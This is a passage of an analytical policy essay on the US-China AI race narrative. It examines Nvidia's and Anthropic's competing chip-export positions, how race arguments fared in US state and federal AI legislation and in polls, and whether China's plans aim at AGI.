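### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

Chip exports are a good test of the business-interest thesis, because two American companies want opposite policies and both argue from American leadership.

Huang (2026), the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*). In his view, the country does best when the whole world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the newest chips first and more of them than anyone else. Nvidia had earlier called export controls "misguided". Sacks has also made a strategic case for selling to China, arguing that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help China make its own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls too, since the controls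 close off customers who would like to buy its chips.

Anthropic needs chips and competes with Chinese AI developers. In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, the company asked the government to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten the limits on chipmaking machines. It also asked for action against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says Chinese developers do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argued that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with these measures.

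Anthropic argued for tighter controls on national grounds, saying that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to automate repression that now requires human enforcers and to strengthen its army. The controls would also benefit Anthropic commercially by leaving competitors with less compute and making its products harder to copy. They would cost Anthropic little, because it doesn't sell chips.

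Anthropic is inconsistent about the word "race". It objected that the term gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", but then described the competition as "in large part a race for compute" and hoped that democracies would be "winning in 2028". Its safety argument has a tension that is harder to resolve. Anthropic warned that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without prudent checks, and proposed a longer American lead to prevent this. But that lead would not end the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic would be building some of the most powerful systems itself.

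Much of the dispute is about the difference between buying a chip and using one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, told exporters in May that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips owned by a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Anthropic cited a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia.

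Nvidia's argument made headway first. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for licences, according to Newsday. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not one of its newest, to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) puts the government's share of those sales at 25%. Officials wrote the change into the rules in January, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announces case-by-case review of applications for the H200 and similar chips. These deals gave the government a financial interest in exports it regulates.

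Eleven weeks after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia could afford to wait, as its share price rose by more than 1,300% between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and October 2026, even though the United States restricted its exports to China throughout that time.

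In November 2026 US policy moved closer to what Anthropic had asked for. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November without the usual public comment period. Exporters now need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Exporters and data centres must also investigate whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

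American policy in early December 2026 therefore eases some limits on Chinese access to American chips and tightens others. The January rule lets Nvidia apply to sell H200s to approved buyers in China, while the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips in neighbouring countries.

Anthropic had asked for the second of these changes in May, but a scandal at Nvidia seems to have influenced the timing more. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and may have passed some of them to China. He testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), officials say the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.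 The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also a sign that the scandal had influenced policy. Officials had probably been working on the rule for some time and found November a convenient time for it.

Nvidia soon reinstated Huang. The Senate hearing in December showed how talk of an AI race can be used against a company that engages in it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, as saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Huang agreed that America had to win. But to Scott, winning meant that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national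 security at risk to raise Nvidia's profits.

The White House was friendlier. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators of both parties have used the race narrative against the industry's most prominent supplier, which suggests that the narrative is not simply a tool of the industry.

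### From interest to motive

Each company's opinion on chips suits its business, but that doesn't prove the business produced the opinion, because people also choose employers who share their views. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they were uneasy about how fast it was moving, according to Transformer. Anyone who expects AI to upset the balance of power within a few years might want to keep chips from China whether or not doing so was profitable. Someone who has spent thirty years persuading the world to use American chips may be just as sincere in thinking that America gains when the world uses them.

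Belief and profit are especially hard to separate in the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His widely read 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and by spring 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. He may have written the essay to promote an investment he had in mind, or he may have invested in what he already believed. The second explanation fits slightly better because the essay came before the fund.

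A claim that the speaker had reason to doubt would be stronger evidence of motive. The closest example is a *New Yorker* report, cited in Transformer, about Sam Altman of OpenAI. It says he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is damaging if the official was right, but it is one official's judgment about one person, and Altman could have believed a false rumour.

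Companies have also asked for rules that would cost them money. In OpenAI's letter asking for relief from state laws, Lehane also proposed requiring AI companies to give "meaningful amounts of compute" to public universities. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests creating a regulatory organisation for frontier AI, although the company sees no need for new federal regimes that duplicate existing law on everyday applications. The joint slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026 could have cost Anthropic more than either proposal, because the company makes its money from new models.

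Such requests are some evidence that companies want more than profit, but they don't prove it. A rule that costs a large company $10 million can still help that company if it would cost a start-up $5 million the start-up doesn't have. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking this kind of advantage. The accusation is more plausible when a company asks for a licensing scheme with high fixed costs than when it asks for a general slowdown, which would hold back the leaders as well.

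A company's claims can be true whatever its motive. Anthropic had an interest in reporting that Chinese companies were evading the chip controls, but it was right about the gap, and the Commerce Department later moved to close it. Huang had a strong reason to play down smuggling, so his admission to the Senate that he believes it happens carries more weight than the same statement from a competitor. Claims that outsiders cannot check deserve the most suspicion. Unlike Anthropic, the public cannot see which accounts are copying the company's models, although Anthropic also cites descriptions of the practice by a Chinese state-owned outlet and a former ByteDance researcher.

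The best argument in Transformer's article is that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. If the Chinese government is not pursuing the goal that American companies describe, the race narrative would be wrong even if no one had ever profited from it.

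## Has the race argument changed laws and public opinion?

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that strict rules would let China win, but this argument has had mixed success. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". On AI laws, the argument has won support in the White House, but it did not persuade the Senate to suspend state AI laws in 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have all since adopted laws on frontier AI. Most voters also favor safety rules over speed when pollsters ask them to choose.

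### What senators heard

The argument was familiar in Congress before any of these decisions. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three recurring beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building American values into it.

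Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, contrasted America's "market-driven approach" with China's state-driven one and warned senators against adopting Chinese rules. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was making AI reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens democracy and open markets. Leach also argues that senators repeated the industry's hopes for AI without its caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

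This method can show which ideas were raised, but not how much they mattered. Leach did the coding alone and did not count how often each belief came up. The number of witnesses is also unclear, since Leach gives 21 in one place and describes industry as "ten of sixteen" in another. Some of the quotations support the thesis only loosely. Gupta said in the same statement that "something needs to be done", and Coons's worry about Chinese values could just as well be a reason to regulate AI.

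### SB 1047 and the moratorium

Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned in 2024 that the safety-testing bill would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his veto message gave other reasons and did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether people would use a system in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry in mind. The China argument may have influenced him in private, but the public record doesn't show it.

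A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It is less strict than SB 1047 would have been. Opponents of SB 1047 can claim some credit for that, but many of them had complained about the burden on start-ups and open-weight developers, an objection that has little to do with China.

The argument came closest to changing federal law in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says the moratorium's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, said that month that America should "outrace" China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

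However, the moratorium was a short passage in a huge budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it. The moratorium's sponsors had got it into a bill that their party badly wanted to pass, so the vote doesn't show that a majority of the House accepted the argument about China.

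The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1 in a separate vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had turned against it because it would disrupt her state's AI laws. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own rules, "we can't block states from standing in the gap" to protect people, including "Tennessee creators and precious children". Protecting specific groups of constituents mattered more to her than a possible Chinese lead. The count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once it was clear he had lost.

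### From an executive order to a bargain

In December 2025, after Congress had refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to block them by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order presents this as necessary to win a race against America's adversaries, so the race argument is more directly linked to the decision here than in California. But the order also cites the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, and Trump could have signed it for that reason alone.

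An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop states from passing new ones. Later the same month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, though she first obtained changes, including lower fines, that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027 the act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

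The White House may have had more influence over states that Republicans govern. It told Utah legislators that it categorically opposed a bill on AI safety and transparency, and the bill stalled. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. Utah's legislators could have deferred to a president of their own party whether or not they accepted the argument about a race with China.

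In Congress, supporters of preemption have had to offer more and more in return for it. The 2025 moratorium would have barred states from regulating AI and set no federal safety rules in place of state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill to suspend state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the suspension would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. They would also face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and a safety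 group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators were offering still more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Someone who thought every month counted against China would be unlikely to want officials to have that power. The race argument has helped keep preemption on the agenda, but preemption hasn't won enough votes without safety rules attached. Meanwhile, New York has opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

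### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Under the main terms, reported in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company will set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check whether they work, and form a board committee to review the results.

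Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents. The signatories did agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and external audits were already in the House draft and the Illinois law.

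The race argument probably helps explain why the accord is voluntary. That day Trump promised not to "stifle" AI and said the contest with China would have a winner, a loser and no second place. But he held the meeting because many Americans are afraid of AI and object to data centres near their homes, so public worry better explains why there is an accord at all.

His remarks also showed that the argument can be used to reject restraint whether America's lead is narrow or wide. Opponents of regulation usually say that America should not regulate AI because China might overtake it. Trump, however, said that America was "leading by a lot", and gave this as a reason to do little with China about AI: "Why would I want to do anything?"

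### Do rules slow companies down?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, has made the most systematic attempt to refute the argument. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight now to gain an unbeatable lead, and deal with the risks afterwards. He asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, rather than whether "arms race" is a fair description.

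In Abiri's analysis, the argument needs three premises:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- Safety rules cost enough money or time to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hasty, lightly governed development takes away.

He thinks all three are false, but the argument fails if even one is. For example, if rules barely slow companies down, abolishing them gains almost nothing, no matter how valuable a lead is.

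Critics of regulation say it does harm in three ways: companies spend money on compliance that they could have spent on research, they lose time waiting for approval, and founders and investors move to countries with fewer rules. Abiri accepts that bad regulation can do this. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to a study he cites. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages. In Britain, 43% of technology founders told the industry group Tech Nation that they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. This is weaker evidence, because founders who consider moving may not do so, and they also complained about a shortage of capital.

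China provides evidence for both sides. Since 2023 its regulators have required security assessments of generative AI offered to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials assessed it. Later applicants often got through in weeks, and by March 2025 China had registered 346 services. These rules undermine the claim that American companies are competing with unregulated ones, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American models while the rules were in force. But Beijing had also dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its draft rules, apparently because it wanted the industry to grow, so Chinese officials seem to have thought that strict rules would slow that growth.

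Much of Abiri's evidence that rules can cost companies little, or even help them, comes from other industries. British financial start-ups that joined a "regulatory sandbox", where they could test products under the regulator's supervision, raised about 15% more money and reached the market faster. But a sandbox makes existing rules easier to live with, so its success is weak evidence about the cost of adding new ones. IBM reported that common standards for tracking where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but it had adopted those standards by choice. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets as early evidence about AI. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors said that clear regulation would do most to help the digital asset market grow.

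His example from medicine may even support the opposite conclusion. After the US Food and Drug Administration began collecting fees from drug companies and working to deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Good administration evidently makes a great difference, but a ten-month wait would still use up most or all of a lead that analysts measure in months.

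Europe is the example American politicians mention most often. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Bradford accepts that privacy rules also impose real costs, especially on smaller firms.

None of this measures what an AI safety law costs a frontier developer, and independent estimates are scarce. The cost surely depends on the kind of rule. California and New York mostly require the largest companies to publish documents and report incidents. That takes staff and lawyers, but a developer can keep training its next model meanwhile, and small firms, which suffered most under Dodd-Frank, are largely exempt. A rule that makes developers wait for permission, as the Senate draft might, could delay them much more. So the premise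 that rules slow companies substantially is doubtful for the state laws that opponents have fought hardest, and more plausible for licensing or approval before release.

### What voters choose

Americans support leading in AI, though how strongly depends on how pollsters ask. In a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public seems to consider winning the race "a top national priority". That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because respondents rated leadership without being asked to weigh it against anything else.

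Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% considered it somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30. Three times as many Americans thought China was ahead (36%) as thought the United States was (12%), so complacency does not explain the lack of enthusiasm.

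When pollsters make people choose between safety and speed in AI development, most usually choose safety. Gallup asked American adults whether Washington should keep its rules on data security and safe AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or put speed first and accept fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, while 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the successor to the 2021 commission that wanted America to win the AI contest, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in this result.

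The choice Gallup offered did not mention China, but other pollsters have included it. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might cede America's lead to China, and more Republicans favored this than opposed it. A year earlier, the company had found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead, so voters want both when they don't have to choose.

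Trump's voters are more divided. In its May 2026 poll, Politico asked them to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then develops it faster, and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Both groups chose safety far less often than the Republicans in Gallup's poll, 79% of whom did. This suggests that naming China lowers support for safety on the right, though the gap doesn't measure the size of that effect because the polls took place at different times and offered different choices to different groups.

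Preemption is unpopular. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 16% supported barring states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Politico's finding that 59% of Trump voters would rather have Washington than the states set the rules is compatible with this, since people can want a federal law and still object to having no rules until it passes.

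The institute's survey also shows how much the options offered can change people's answers. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to have one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements and other guardrails. Polls that offer a choice between strict rules and a Chinese victory may similarly overstate how far apart the two sides are.

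Experiments could isolate the effect of wording, but there are few of them. In the largest recent one, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and varied whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. This preference was among the strongest in the United States and was not statistically significant in China. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety. But the proposals did not mention a race, and "innovation" is a milder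 goal than beating a rival.

Evidence on how race wording affects opinion is older. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Americans different messages about an arms race with China. Among those warned about the risks of such a race, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI was 27% lower. The other messages had little effect. The researchers asked about military spending and cooperation, but not about regulation.

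In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, support for policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. This is the clearest sign that the argument can change people's views on how fast to develop AI, although two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option. The pollsters asked the same people before and after raising the threat, so some may have changed their answer because they guessed what the poll was testing. A better test would randomly split a sample in half, ask both halves to choose between strict and light rules, and mention China to only one half.

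## Is China trying to win the same race?

The warning that regulation would let China win assumes that China is trying to win the same race. American officials rarely question this assumption. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". China's government does want to lead in AI, and its companies and armed forces compete with America's. But there is little public evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence.

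Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his central point: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Ó hÉigeartaigh finds strong forms of the race narrative almost only in the West, where many of the people who promote them stand to gain. He describes the existing race to AGI as mostly between American companies.

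He does think it "plausible" that AI will one day let whoever leads keep the lead indefinitely. His thesis is about what China is trying to do now, so someone could accept it and still want America to hurry in case China's aims change.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that the country's leaders have not made it a national target. They also see no sign of a "Manhattan-type Project", a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Official plans are a good check on this because Chinese ministries and provinces have to act on them.

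### What Chinese planners want

China's State Council, the executive branch of its government, set three goals in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017): to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead in some technologies by 2025, and to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted a "first-mover advantage" and hoped to occupy the "commanding heights of AI technology". In October 2018, Xi Jinping likewise told the Politburo that China had to hold the high ground in core AI technologies. China's government was describing its AI goals in terms of leadership well before Trump's executive orders.

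But the planners wanted to lead an industry, and they described no point at which the contest would end. Their target for 2030 was a core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, and related industries ten times that size. They listed uses in factories, hospitals, courts and the armed forces. They also hoped that AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. That is an alarming aim, but a government can pursue it without superintelligence. The planners admitted that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in theory and algorithms.

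The State Council emphasised adoption in its August 2025 instructions to ministries and provinces, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). It set targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" a new kind of economy and society built on AI. The smart devices include AI-equipped phones, cars and household appliances, so people replacing their old phones could bring the country much closer to these targets. Still, an official who has to report adoption rates has more reason to spread AI than to help build the world's best model.

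Most of the instructions concern practical uses, from agricultural drones to care for the elderly. The State Council also wants to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs, to soften AI's effect on employment. China's main economic planning body took a similar view in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Transformer reported that the article compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This comparison treats AI as a general-purpose technology.

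The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, does mention AGI. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but treats the word "explore" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that making today's models larger is the only route to AGI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post, points out that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. It concludes that the planners probably did not understand what AGI would mean, in which case China's restraint may end once they do.

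Readers of the plan disagree about how ambitious it is. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that many passages repeat the instructions of August 2025 almost word for word. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models. But the planners promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), recalled that five years earlier Chinese officials had mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States. Shortly before the plan's adoption, Arcesati predicted in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that China would "bet big" on AI systems such as robots.

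These judgments are compatible if the planners are bold about chips, robots and adoption but cautious about AGI. Their urgency about self-reliance is a response to export controls. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the 15th was China's first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips.

### A term with two meanings

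Translators usually render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "AGI", but a more literal translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence". American technology companies use "AGI" for human-level AI, and many people at these companies expect its arrival to be a turning point in history. The Chinese phrase can mean that too, but it can also mean AI that handles many kinds of task, unlike a system that only recognises faces or only plays chess. A chatbot that writes both poems and software already meets this weaker definition.

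The sentence in the Five-Year Plan could therefore mean that China will look for a route to human-level AI, or only that it will develop more versatile systems. Commenters on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* disagreed about this. One preferred the weaker meaning and said the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another answered that a five-year plan matters more than those earlier documents because it sets the country's main priorities, which usually affect promotions.

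The wording gives some support to each side. Exploring paths to something suggests that it doesn't exist yet, which favours the stronger meaning. But the same sentence encourages work on AI agents, robots and models that handle images as well as text, all of which exist now. Half a sentence like this is weak evidence that China has an AGI programme or that it doesn't.

Chinese scientists also disagree with each other, and with many Americans, about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI must be "embodied", meaning it must act in the physical world. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford, told Transformer that he rarely finds in China the "epic, messianic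 narrative" that Americans attach to AGI.

Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, draw a very different conclusion from this variety. They say China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and is backing several routes at once: large models, systems modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and embodied AI. On this view, adopting AI can also help China pursue AGI. A factory robot does useful work while supplying a steady stream of data about the physical world, which several leading Chinese scientists think an early AGI will need.

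This is a good answer to anyone who infers from China's adoption targets that its government has no interest in AGI, but a weaker one to Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a country can pursue AGI for decades without trying to get there first. A government trying to be first would probably put most of its money into whichever route looked fastest. China is funding several routes, which so far looks more like ordinary research policy.

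### Scarce chips or different aims?

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. When Chan wrote Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba planned to spend about $50 billion over three years, or $17 billion a year, though it was going to spend more, according to a Bloomberg report that Chan cited to Congress. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by Epoch AI's estimates.

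Chinese state support narrows this gap somewhat but is hard to measure. Amadori and colleagues, who work for organisations concerned about the dangers of superintelligence, mention a government investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. The announcement they cite came from Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, so companies would probably receive much of this money as loans.

Low spending could mean China wants something different, or that it wants the same thing and can't afford it. Chan thinks both necessity and policy play a part. Export controls and a shortage of capital make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in compute, so they try to get more out of each chip. Alibaba, for example, stores the numbers in its models less precisely, which can halve the memory the models need. A company in this position would work on efficiency whatever it thought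 about AGI.

Two decisions by the Chinese government help to distinguish between the explanations. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the United States–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also describes official pressure on AI developers to use domestic hardware. A government that expected a decisive prize within two or three years would more likely have bought every chip it could. Chinese officials may reasonably have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again, but accepting slower progress now in return for independence later makes sense only if they expected the contest to last.

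The other decision is whether to pool the chips China already has. Because chips are scarce, pooling them could let one large project train a model that no single company could. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted move to do this. The State Council does want "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and a national network to connect data centres. It describes the network as a way to match supply with demand and give users cheap, easy access to compute, so the network resembles an electricity grid more than a Manhattan Project. The clusters would be more useful than the network if the government ever wanted to sprint.

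China's policy on chips is poor evidence for either explanation. The State Council asks for breakthroughs in AI chips, and the Five-Year Plan has a section on technological self-reliance. But a country needs chips for cars, missiles and chatbots, and would want its own supply after an embargo even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

A shortage of advanced chips may also have shaped what Chinese officials want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that a strategy based on adoption suits a country with strong industries, plentiful data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers. If advanced chips became plentiful, part of this reasoning would no longer apply. The government's present aims seem to differ from those in the race narrative, but they could change if its resources do.

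Chinese companies' ambitions are harder to reconcile with Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Bloomberg reported that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had made AGI the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Chan treats DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions, but they are two of China's most important developers.

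In the United States, too, companies rather than the government are building the systems that might become AGI. If OpenAI's ambition counts as American racing, DeepSeek's should count as Chinese racing, even though the Chinese state has not adopted that ambition. Chinese companies are therefore in the race, though they have less money and fewer chips than American companies and their models trail by months. The Chinese state could also direct these private companies more easily than Washington could direct Google.

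### Opposing hegemony, seeking influence

Chinese diplomats condemn the goal of dominance. At a United Nations Security Council debate on AI in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and "maliciously" obstructing other countries' development (quoted in Abiri). He obviously meant the United States, which had restricted chip sales to China nine months earlier. China's State Council, in its instructions of August 2025, calls AI "an international public good" and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities.

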